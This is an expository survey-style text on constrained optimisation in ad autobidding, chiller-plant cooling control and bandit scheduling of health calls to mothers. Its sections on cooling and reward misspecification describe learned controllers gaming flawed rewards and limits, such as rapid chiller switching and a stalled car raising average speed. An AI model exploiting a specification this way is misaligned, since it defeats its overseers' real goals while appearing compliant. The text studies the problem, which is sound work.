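Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, combine the two. Their learner has a total budget $B$ for $K$ episodes and may sit out an episode at no cost. It plans each episode as if the limit on expected cost were

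$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)B}{K},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{\text{bound on the total learning error}}{B}.$$

With 10,000 episodes, a budget of 5,000 and an error bound of 500, the learner aims for 0.45 per episode instead of 0.5. With high probability, it then stays within the budget throughout training. The safety margin reduces reward, and under the theorem, the average reward in this example can fall short by up to 20% of the most any episode could earn. Brantley and colleagues tested only the version with limits on expected cost, because they knew of no benchmark for hard budgets.

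A total budget lets a bidder spend less in one episode and more in another. For money this is usually harmless, because a dollar saved today can be spent tomorrow. A limit on average return permits a different kind of transfer.

### Ten for two, then ten for fourteen

Advertisers often ask for as many *conversions* as possible, meaning sales or sign-ups, at an average cost below a target. The software then maximises value, and spending matters only through the limit. With κ for the most the advertiser will pay on average per unit of value, the problem is

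$$\max_x\;\sum_j x_jv_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j x_jp_j\le\kappa\sum_j x_jv_j .$$

With a multiplier α on this limit, a slot contributes $v_j+\alpha(\kappa v_j-p_j)$, which is positive when the price is below

$$b_j=\Big(\kappa+\frac1\alpha\Big)v_j .$$

The multiplier on a budget lowers bids below value. Here the bid is always above κ times value, and a larger α only lowers it toward that level.

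When κ = 1, the total value must be at least the total spending. A bidder can then buy one slot worth 10 for 2 and two more slots, also worth 10 each, for 14 each.

| Purchase | Value | Price | Total value | Total spent | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 10 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Third | 10 | 14 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The second purchase loses 4, but total value still exceeds total spending, 20 to 16. The third uses the remaining slack. At that point α is 2.5, because 4 units of slack yield 10 units of value, and the bid for a slot worth 10 is $1.4\times10=14$. If values are in dollars, the slack is the advertiser's profit, and the optimiser has spent all of it. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) shows the same pattern for any set of slots. Total value minus total spending rises as the bidder raises its bids from zero towards value, and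 beyond that point every additional slot costs more than it is worth.

Some platforms run separate systems for the budget and the average return. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) found that calculating a bid for the return target and then lowering it for the budget can badly violate the limits. In tests on data from a large advertising platform, running both systems independently and using the smaller bid multiplier did almost as well as fully coordinating them.

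### When buying at a loss makes sense

All three purchases are correct for the stated objective. A young company that wants as many customers as possible without losing money overall would rather get 30 in value for 30 in spending than 10 for 2. An advertiser that wants profit would stop after the first purchase and keep 8.

The difference can be large in a realistic market, where prices vary widely. Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, prove for a smooth range of prices that the software always raises its average cost to the target and that its highest payment is at least the target. Suppose the cheapest conversion costs $1, the next costs $2, and so on. With a target average of $10, the software buys about 20 conversions and pays about $20 for the last. If each conversion is worth $10 to the advertiser, the total profit is zero.

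A target of $5 fixes this. The software then buys ten conversions at prices up to $10, for the maximum profit of $50. But the right target depends on the whole range of prices. If ten more conversions became available for almost nothing, the same target would lead the software to pay up to about $16 for a conversion, even though a conversion is worth no more than before. The six or so conversions above $10 would together lose about $19.

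Wrong values make the problem worse. Suppose the first customer in the table would have bought the product without the advertisement. The software records a value of 10, but the advertisement added nothing, so after two purchases the advertiser has paid 16 for a true gain of 10. *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) defines value as what the advertisement adds, which the bidder has to learn. When the estimate is too uncertain relative to the pressure from the limits, the bidder explores in a controlled way. Regret and violations grow as $\sqrt T$ if the bidder sees the highest competing bid after each auction, and as $T^{2/3}$ if it learns only whether it won. The tests combined real auction data with simulated elements, so it is unclear how the method would perform in a live campaign.

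### When the loss falls on another advertiser

One bidder's slack can also keep a slot from an advertiser that values it more. For example, advertiser A might get a slot worth $10 for nothing because nobody else bids. A second slot is worth $1 to A and $10 to advertiser B, who bids $10. A bids $11, wins, and pays $10. In total, A gets $11 of value for $10, so it meets its limit. B cannot respond because winning would cost it $11 for a slot it values at $10. The two slots produce $11 of value, whereas giving the second to B would produce $20.

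When every bidder in second-price auctions scales its bids by one factor and none can gain by changing it, the outcome has at least half of the best possible *liquid welfare*, the most that advertisers would pay for what they receive, given their limits. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) summarises the proof. If a slot goes to the wrong bidder, the price is at least the right bidder's bid, which is at least what the slot is worth to that bidder. The value lost on such slots is therefore no more than the winners' spending, which their limits keep below the value they receive. With two bidders, Mehta's partly random auction raises the guaranteed share to about 53%, but no truthful auction that treats bidders alike can guarantee more than half as the number of bidders grows.

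These results describe an equilibrium, which bidding software may never reach. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* found that three bidders can cycle forever, much like the multiplier on the power grid. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that when bidders face only budget limits, adaptive pacing secures half of the best expected welfare even if it never settles, apart from an error that shrinks relative to the total over time. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) extends the result to limits on average return. In simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing, Gaitonde and colleagues found that Adam, an update rule popular for training neural networks, lowered individual bidders' regret but also lowered the market's welfare.

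### Google's daily budget is a monthly average

An advertiser on Google Ads sets an "average daily budget". Google's *About spending limits* explains that most campaigns can cost up to twice that budget in a day and up to 30.4 times it in a month. With a budget of $10, the limits are $20 and $304. If clicks worth $23 arrive before the system stops the ads, Google charges $20 and covers the rest. Once spending reaches the monthly limit, the campaign stops until the first of the next month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*.

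Overdelivery is meant to spend more on days with more traffic and less on quiet ones. That makes sense for a large online shop, but a plumber who can take only ten calls a day gains little from advertisements that bring another ten, and neither limit accounts for the missed calls. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* says that advertisers cannot opt out or use the average daily budget to set a strict daily cap.

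On 1 June 2026, Google changed how its system paces spending for campaigns scheduled for only part of the month. In Google's example, a campaign with a daily budget of $100 runs on 20 days. The system used to aim for $2,000 a month, and it now aims for $3,040. The daily and monthly limits have not changed, so the extra $1,040 is slack that they already allowed but the system left unspent. An advertiser who wants to keep monthly spending near $2,000 would have to cut the daily budget to about $66.

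### Narrower limits and what they cost

The most direct remedy for cross-subsidy is a *marginal constraint*, which applies the target to each purchase separately. The software then never bids more than κ times value. It would buy only the first slot in the table, for a profit of 8. In the market with evenly spread prices, a maximum of $10 per conversion would yield ten conversions instead of the 20 that an average of $10 allows, a heavy loss for an advertiser that wants volume.

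Mehta and Perlroth, who work at Google, give another argument for averages. A platform that sees a maximum bid of $10 could raise its minimum price to $10 and take all the profit. If the advertiser instead sets an average of $5, the platform earns $5 per conversion whatever the minimum price is, so it earns most by selling as many conversions as possible. The argument applies only if the platform can change its prices after seeing the bids. Mehta and Perlroth acknowledge that audits and repeated dealings reduce this risk.

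A shorter accounting window stops slack from moving between periods. If the cost target applied to each day separately, cheap conversions on Monday could not offset expensive ones on Tuesday, although they could still offset expensive ones later on Monday. But a shorter window also makes the measured cost per conversion noisier. If a campaign averages four conversions a day and they arrive independently, about 24% of days will bring two or fewer. With steady spending, the cost per conversion on those days is at least twice the expected figure, even if the bidding software is working correctly. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) treats the target as a soft limit partly because the true cost per conversion is known only after bidding ends.

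An advertiser can impose a stricter daily limit by setting a lower average daily budget. On Google Ads, lowering the average from $100 to $50 ensures that no day costs more than $100, but it also halves the monthly limit from $3,040 to $1,520.

Hard stops work well for budgets. In *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the bidder never exceeds its budget because it bids only when the remaining money covers the payment. However, a campaign that spends too fast misses later slots. A similar stop for average return would reject any purchase that takes total spending above total value. It would still let the bidder pay 14 for the slot worth 10, because the earlier bargain covers the loss. If the two slots came in the opposite order, it would reject the expensive one.

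## Cooling large buildings: costs that nobody wrote down

Bidding software can enforce a spending cap because it can count every dollar. A building's cooling plant has costs that no meter records, such as wear on its machines, and an optimiser that receives only energy use and temperatures does not account for them.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems. One was at a university campus and the other at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The paper is unusually useful because it explains how the limits were drawn up.

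### Eighty-three limits and one reward

A chiller plant cools the water that takes heat out of a building. The chillers are large refrigeration machines, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Trane's existing controller ran this equipment by fixed rules. Every five minutes, the learned controller, BCOOLER, read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes.

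Everything else the building managers wanted had to be a limit. There were 59 limits on actions, such as a maximum target temperature for a chiller, and 24 on observations, meaning future sensor readings. For most settings, each decision had four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy every action limit.
2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to predict energy use and the highest reading of each limited sensor over the next 15 minutes.
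3. Discard any combination for which $\mu+\sigma>u$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions and $u$ is the limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, try a promising but uncertain one instead.

For limits that set a minimum, the networks predicted the lowest reading. Trane's rules took over when no combination was predicted to meet the limits, after a large violation, or when an operator switched BCOOLER off.

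This method is a shield with a learned model and has no Lagrange multiplier. Luo and colleagues filtered actions instead of penalizing violations, partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values. The action limits were certain to hold, but meeting the observation limits depended on accurate predictions.

BCOOLER alternated daily with Trane's rules for three months at each site. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the smaller saving to the campus and the larger to the commercial building. Both controllers stayed within the observation limits most of the time, at similar rates.

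The comparison is fairly strong because Trane's rules had just been retuned for the trials. However, savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, and three months is too short to show slow damage to equipment.

### Which limits came first

The researchers, Trane and the building managers drew up a long list of limits before the trials. The managers had never had to state their requirements in this form. They could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it much harder to list every unacceptable one in advance.

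The later changes that Luo and colleagues describe all dealt with limits that were too strict or contradicted each other. Sometimes no settings passed all the filters, and the team traced this to conflicting limits. Several times, Trane's rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, so the team relaxed those limits. Some sensor limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

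Luo and colleagues do not report any harmful behaviour that led someone to add a missing limit. One constraint stopped chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours, but the researchers do not say whether it was on the original list. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, partly because the model would otherwise have had to predict cooling needs two hours ahead. The researchers also did not let BCOOLER choose the order in which chillers start, because that order affects how evenly the machines share the work over several weeks.

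Limits that are too strict are relatively easy to find, because the controller runs out of options or saves less energy than it could. A missing limit produces neither sign, and a harmful action that saves energy counts as a success. Regular comparisons with the old rules might have caught an obvious problem like rapid switching, but probably not slow damage.

People also write limits for behaviour they can imagine. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the Google system that preceded BCOOLER. That system also followed limits set by operators, and it surprised them by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. Operators could just as easily fail to anticipate a harmful strategy.

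### Twenty-four starts a day

Suppose a plant has two chillers, and the cooling load alternates between low and high every half-hour. At high load, running both chillers uses 500 kilowatts in total, less than one chiller would need. At low load, running both uses 200 kilowatts in total, and running one uses 150. Each time a chiller starts, it uses an extra 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The water stays within its temperature limit whether one chiller runs or both do.

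| Policy | Energy per day | With a tighter temperature limit | Starts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chillers always on | 8,400 kWh | 8,568 kWh | 0 |
| Second chiller off at every low load | 7,920 kWh | 8,076 kWh | 24 |
| Second chiller off at most once every two hours | 8,160 kWh | 8,322 kWh | 12 |

Without a limit on starts, the best policy restarts the second chiller 24 times a day, which saves 480 kWh, or $48 at 10 cents per kWh. If each start causes $10 of wear, the policy also causes $240 of wear a day, which neither the reward nor the temperature limit includes.

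The tighter temperature limit in the table raises running energy by 2%. The saving from switching then grows from 480 to 492 kWh, which slightly increases the incentive to switch. A higher Lagrange multiplier on temperature would not reduce switching either, since all three policies already meet the limit. If the limit were so tight that one chiller could not meet it even at low load, switching could stop, but only because both chillers would have to run all day.

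The two-hour rule addresses the problem, but the optimiser uses every start it permits. Doing so saves $24 of electricity and causes $120 of wear. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise each start or set a much lower limit, and both require a rough estimate of what a start costs.

Counting equipment starts would still miss other kinds of wear. *Efficiency and Reliability Joint Optimization of Chiller Plants* warns that fast water flow can save energy in some conditions but also cause vibration and erode or corrode the tubes.

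### A reward for sharing the work

In the example, nobody included wear at all. A designer can also include it and choose the wrong measure, as happened in a simulation by a team from DeepMind. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to run one of two chillers at a time and swap them every few hours, so that they would wear evenly. The reward for balanced use was $30h^5$ per step, with

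$$h=-\sum_{i=1}^{2}p_i\log_2 p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is chiller $i$'s share of the running time so far. The value of $h$ is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when only one chiller has run.

If the agent runs only the first chiller for four hours, it earns nothing from this term. If it then runs only the second for an hour, their shares of running time are 80% and 20%, and the term is worth about 6 per step. If the agent instead swaps chillers every five minutes, the shares are equal after ten minutes and the term reaches 30. The term dips to about 20 after 15 minutes and 26 after 25, but the dips shrink as running time builds up, so the term soon stays close to 30.

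One standard algorithm learned to turn the chillers on and off every five minutes. It kept the temperature within bounds and earned the highest total reward, although Wong and colleagues note that such rapid switching damages chillers. The switching also wasted energy because each start used extra power, but the reward for balance outweighed this waste.

Agents penalised directly for frequent switching struggled to learn anything useful. Wong and colleagues instead split the job between two agents. One chose which chillers to run and for how long, up to four hours at a time, while the other adjusted temperatures in between. The pair ran each chiller for a few hours at a time and used 10% less energy, but earned a lower total reward. Wong and colleagues say agent behaviour in their real-world work motivated the study, but they did not test the method in a real building.

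### A limit on a thermometer

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a mismatch between sensors. One limit required the building's main water supply to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the shared pipe. The sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher, so a chiller set to 45°F produced water that the main sensor recorded as 43°F. BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F, and the main sensor read exactly 45°F.

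Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered, which is fair if the main sensor was accurate. If the chillers' sensors were accurate instead, the water was at 47°F and broke the intended limit without any recorded violation. Luo and colleagues do not say which sensors were accurate, and BCOOLER could not determine this because its limit applied to the measured temperature.

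### Deployments since the trials

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran experiments for 2,000 hours in a working data centre. Their controller, trained on existing records before it took control, cut cooling energy by 14–21% without violating any safety or operational constraint.

Companies have made similar claims. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports lower energy and water use, whereas BCOOLER's reward did not include water. FLUIX AI (2026) says its system controlled cooling at a data centre in Tennessee for several months, within limits the operators set, and never breached a service agreement. The headline energy saving it reports is modelled.

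These numbers warrant some caution. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) points out that double-digit savings at different sites are not always comparable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats Luo and colleagues' trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe Google's algorithm as similar to theirs. More importantly for unmeasured costs, a report of zero violations covers only the limits someone specified.

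### When a more capable agent does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when a reward leaves out something important. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and scored them on a separate "true" reward. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

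In one traffic simulation, a learned policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to minimise average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving fast, even though the stopped car made no progress.

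In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of those, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. The flawed and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even when optimising the flawed reward lowered the true one.

Greater capability did not always make things worse. In the Atari game, one flawed reward penalised shooting, even though shooting enemies scored points. Larger networks still scored more, because they flew better and survived longer. In the insulin case, whether larger networks did worse depends on whose aims count. They lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money.

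These experiments are now more than four years old and used small networks with no cost limits, so they are only indirect evidence about constrained agents. Later work has added mainly theory. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s ,$$

where $q$ is what people really want, $s$ is an irrelevant feature that the reward also favours, and α is the weight on $q$. Suppose α is 0.6. An option with $q=1$ and $s=0$ scores 0.6, while a worse one with $q=0.8$ and $s=1$ scores 0.88. The optimiser picks the worse one. The paper also gives an example in which training on human preferences lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward had seemed predictive.

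### What constraints make easier

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue that people can state limits more easily than reward weights. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement.

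With the marker alone, every weight produced an agent that met the requirement, and many of the agents also navigated well. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of 49 weight combinations produced a good agent that met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced a good agent that met them all.

Roy and colleagues then gave each requirement its own Lagrange multiplier and, as in Safety Gym, a cost of 1 for every step that breaks it. They set each limit as a frequency, such as 1% of steps in lava. With five requirements, the agent met them all but stopped making progress towards the goal. It met all five and completed the task only after they added another requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

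The comparison is somewhat biased towards constraints, because each run with fixed penalties had 3 million training steps, against 10 million for the agent with five limits, and good weights might lie between the seven values tested. But the 343 runs used about a billion steps in total and still failed. Luo and colleagues' experience also supports constraints, because they found limits easier to obtain from building managers than penalties.

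Pan and colleagues' nine cases show where this advantage ends. Four of the flawed rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, which is the problem that limits and automatic multipliers address. Five rewards caused harm, but only one of them had this problem. The other four measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road. A limit on a known quantity would not have fixed them, because the designer would first have had to notice what was missing. Nine hand-made examples cannot show how common each mistake is in practice, but they suggest that choosing the weights may be the smaller part of the problem.

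Roy and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cost functions can also produce unforeseen behaviour. A mathematical guarantee covers only what the limit measures. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certifies a simulated controller with a margin of 2.003°C, but a guarantee about temperature would still hold for a controller that wore out its equipment.

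### Learning a limit from the people who follow it

If experienced operators avoid a harm without writing it down, their behaviour may reveal the missing limit. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is a set of methods for inferring limits from such behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews the field. A typical method assumes that the reward is known and calculates how an agent would behave without the missing limit. If the operators keep passing up actions that would earn more reward, the method assigns a cost to those actions. It then retrains the agent and repeats the comparison until the agent behaves like the operators.

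Suppose the logs from the two-chiller plant show that operators restart the second chiller only four times a day. They give up 20 chances to save 20 kWh each, so something other than energy must matter to them. A limit of four starts a day would explain this. If the starts were always six hours apart, a minimum gap of six hours would also explain it, as would a rule that chillers may start only when a new shift arrives. All three limits fit the logs, but only the daily limit would allow all four starts within four hours.

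The operators may also avoid an action for no good reason. Trane's rules used a fixed target temperature for the water returning from the cooling towers. BCOOLER usually chose a lower target, which made the towers work harder but reduced the plant's total energy use. A method that learned limits from Trane's rules could have wrongly treated lower targets as forbidden and prevented this saving.

Even when a limit is real, it may be impossible to tell from the logs how strongly the operators want what it restricts. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, where a known limit allows the second action at most three-quarters of the time. If the demonstrator chooses it exactly that often, any larger reward for that action would produce the same behaviour. The paper is about recovering unknown rewards,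 but inferring limits raises a similar problem. Four starts a day could reflect a strict maximum, or a judgement that further starts are not worth the electricity they save. If electricity became much more expensive, operators making that judgement would choose more starts, while a strict maximum would still hold them to four.

More data of the same kind would not help much. Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but many of the settings in it never changed. Models trained on these records often made predictions that did not depend on the settings, and the researchers eventually trained only on BCOOLER's data. It is also impossible to infer from demonstrations a limit that the operators never had a reason to break. If the cooling load had been steady, nobody would have wanted to restart a chiller 24 times a day, and the logs would look the same whether or not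 wear mattered.

Demonstrations from plants with different loads and electricity prices would rule out some explanations. Another option is to ask building managers about behaviour that an agent proposes, since they could judge particular situations more easily than list rules. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) develops algorithms that choose questions to find out what a designer wanted. It traces wrong rewards partly to designers' mistaken beliefs about the agent. A manager who saw 24 chiller starts in a proposed schedule would probably object, but the schedule would not show water slowly eroding the tubes.

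## Health calls to mothers: one staff budget shared by thousands of cases

In many public services, a single limit covers thousands of people whose only connection is that they need the same scarce staff. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, has this problem in its mMitra programme, which sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. About 90% of these women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but have time to call only a small share each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on SAHELI, a system that began choosing whom to call in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

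### A small model for each mother

In the SAHELI model, a mother is *engaging* in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Otherwise she is *not engaging*. Each week the planner either calls her or leaves her alone. Four probabilities describe her: the chance that she engages next week from each state, with and without a call. For $N$ mothers and $K$ calls a week, the problem is

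$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^t\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,t}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{i,t}\le K\ \text{ in every week } t,$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if mother $i$ is engaging, $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if she gets a call, and β is a discount factor.

This problem is called a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each mother is an "arm", and the arms are restless because their states change even when nobody calls. The problem is also *weakly coupled*, meaning that only the shared cap links the separate decision processes.

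A planner that treated all the mothers as one process would need a state for every combination of their individual states. With 7,668 mothers, the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) gives this growth as the reason the usual methods for CMDPs scale poorly when many components share a resource.

### Putting a price on a call

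Peter Whittle proposed a way round this in 1988. It has five steps:

1. Weaken the cap. Instead of at most $K$ calls every week, require at most $K$ a week on average. Every plan that meets the weekly cap also meets the average cap, so the best achievable reward cannot fall.
2. Replace the average cap with a price λ per call. The score for a week becomes
$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_{i,t}-\lambda a_{i,t}\big)+\lambda K .$$
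3. Split the problem. Each mother has her own term, so the planner can solve $N$ two-state problems separately.
4. For each mother and each state, find the price at which calling and not calling are equally good. This is the *Whittle index*,
$$W(s)=\inf\{\lambda:\;Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call})=Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\},$$
where $Q_\lambda$ is the expected future reward after an action, net of the price of calls, if all later choices are the best ones.
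5. Restore the weekly cap. Each week, rank the mothers by the index of their present state and call the top $K$.

The ranking requires the problem to be *indexable*, meaning that once the price is high enough that a mother in a given state is not worth calling, raising it further never makes her worth calling again. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is often difficult to establish. The index is a heuristic. Finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard, which puts it beyond any known efficient method, but under certain conditions the index policy approaches the optimum as the numbers of mothers and calls grow together.

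### Three mothers and one call

Suppose a health worker can call one of three mothers each week, and none of the mothers is currently engaging. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a call has no effect on a mother who is already engaging and that all future weeks count equally.

Write $p$ for a mother's chance of engaging next week without a call, $g$ for the amount by which a call raises it, and $q$ for the chance that she continues once she is engaging. The call's effect is $g$ in the first week, $g(q-p)$ in the second, $g(q-p)^2$ in the third, and so on. The sum is the index, measured in extra engaging weeks per call:

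$$W=\frac{g}{1-(q-p)} .$$

| Mother | Engages without a call | Engages after a call | Continues once engaging | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Bina | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Chitra | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.25 |

A planner that considered only next week would call Asha, because the call raises her chance of engaging by 40 percentage points. But Asha often comes back on her own and often lapses again, so the effect fades quickly. Bina rarely comes back without a call but tends to stay once she does, so the index ranks her first.

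The example also shows why step 5 is necessary. With a Lagrange multiplier just below 0.25, it is worth calling every mother who is not engaging, an average of 1.05 calls a week in the long run. Just above 0.25, calling Chitra is no longer worthwhile, and the average falls to 0.45. The right multiplier for an average of one call a week is therefore 0.25, where calling Chitra and not calling her are equally good. But in the first week, calls to Asha and Bina are both worth more than 0.25, so the plan based on the multiplier includes at least two calls, whereas the ranking selects only Bina.

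### The first field trial

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real mother, and few mothers stay in the programme long enough for anyone to estimate them individually. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) pooled the records of 4,238 earlier participants. They sorted these mothers into 40 groups by how they behaved in weeks without a call, estimated the effect of a call within each group, and trained a model to assign new mothers to groups from details such as age, education and income. Each group had two states, so the system needed only 80 index values.

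The trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 mothers, randomly divided into three groups of about 7,668. Everyone received the automated messages and could request a call, and one group got nothing further. In each of the other two, health workers made an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks. They chose mothers by index in one group and in order of enrolment, a method known as *round robin*, in the other.

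The researchers measured cumulative drops in engagement by counting how many fewer mothers were engaging each week than at the start and adding up the weekly counts. A mother who stopped for five weeks counts five times. The group without extra calls had 1,944 drops.

| Comparison | Drops prevented | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index against no extra calls | 622 | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Round robin against no extra calls | 101 | 5.2% | 0.740 |
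| Index against round robin | 521 | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The evidence that index-based calls beat no calls is decent, but the evidence that they beat round robin is weaker, with a difference significant only at the 10% level. It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the index itself. In the first week, every index-based call went to a mother who was not engaging, compared with 64% of round-robin calls. Simply calling mothers who had stopped listening might have captured some of the benefit, but no group received calls under that rule.

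### Training the model for the decision

The first system estimated the probabilities as accurately as possible and then used them to rank mothers. *Decision-focused learning* instead trains the predictive model to improve the choice of whom to call. It calculates the indices from the model's predictions, uses past records to estimate how much engagement the resulting policy would produce, and adjusts the model to raise that estimate. Prediction errors that don't change the ranking don't affect the estimate.

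Verma and colleagues report a trial with 9,000 mothers in three equal groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented 560 drops, or about 31%, and the older two-stage approach prevented 181, or about 10%.

The two-stage result is much smaller than the 32% in the first trial, even though health workers called about 10% of the group each week instead of 3%. The populations and estimation methods differed, so the trials are not exact repeats. Still, the first trial's effect may not carry over to another year or another version of the model. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) describes a related system that ARMMAN plans to use in Kilkari, a larger programme with 3 million active participants.

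### From listening to health

Listening is only a proxy for the programme's goals, because a mother who hears more messages may not change what she does. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) found significantly more listening but only tentative signs of better behaviour and health.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial of 34,453 mothers in three cohorts. Health workers called about 35% of the eligible mothers in the treatment group, once each. The researchers also ran the ranking on the control group to find the mothers it would have selected. About 1,550 mothers later completed a survey of 23 questions about health knowledge and behaviour, conducted by interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in.

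| Answer, first two cohorts | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's reported birth weight was at least 2.5 kg | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The researchers highlight these three questions and take the answer on birth weight as a sign that the mother knew an important fact about her baby. Most of the other questions showed little difference. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. A standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value near 0.002, and none of the three is that low. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its already high level of listening.

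The comparison could also overstate the effect of the calls. The treatment group in the survey includes only mothers who answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected, while the control group had no such filter. The researchers matched mothers by index, but this would not fully correct for the difference if mothers who answer calls are also more likely to follow health advice.

Verma and colleagues conclude that better engagement leads directly to better health behaviour. That is plausible, but the trial gives only suggestive support. It compared calls with no calls, so it also cannot show whether calling mothers by rank improves health more than calling the same number at random. Mothers reported their own supplement use, and no trial described here measured a medical outcome such as anaemia.

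### Mothers who never get a call

Suppose the programme had 1,000 mothers like Asha, 1,000 like Bina and 1,000 like Chitra, and health workers could make 150 calls a week. In a typical week, about 275 of the mothers like Bina would not be engaging, which is more than the health workers could call. All 150 calls would go to these mothers every week. This would keep an extra 225 mothers engaging, the most that 150 calls a week could achieve, but the 2,000 mothers like Asha and Chitra would never get a call.

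Asha misses out on a call because she often returns without help, and Chitra because a single call helps her so little, even though she is the least likely to return. The objective does not distinguish between these reasons.

*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 people and ten interventions per step. After 1,000 steps, the index policy had never selected almost half of them, while about 30% had received more than 50 interventions each. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) also found that nearly half received nothing. It describes how people who get no support can fall into a state where an intervention helps little, which keeps them at the bottom of the ranking.

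ARMMAN's rules reduce this concentration. The first trial imposed a minimum gap between calls to the same mother, and the later system allowed only one call each. Health workers would eventually run out of mothers like Bina and move on to others. But these limits don't guarantee that every mother gets a call. In the first trial, 80% of the index group had received no call from the ranking after seven weeks.

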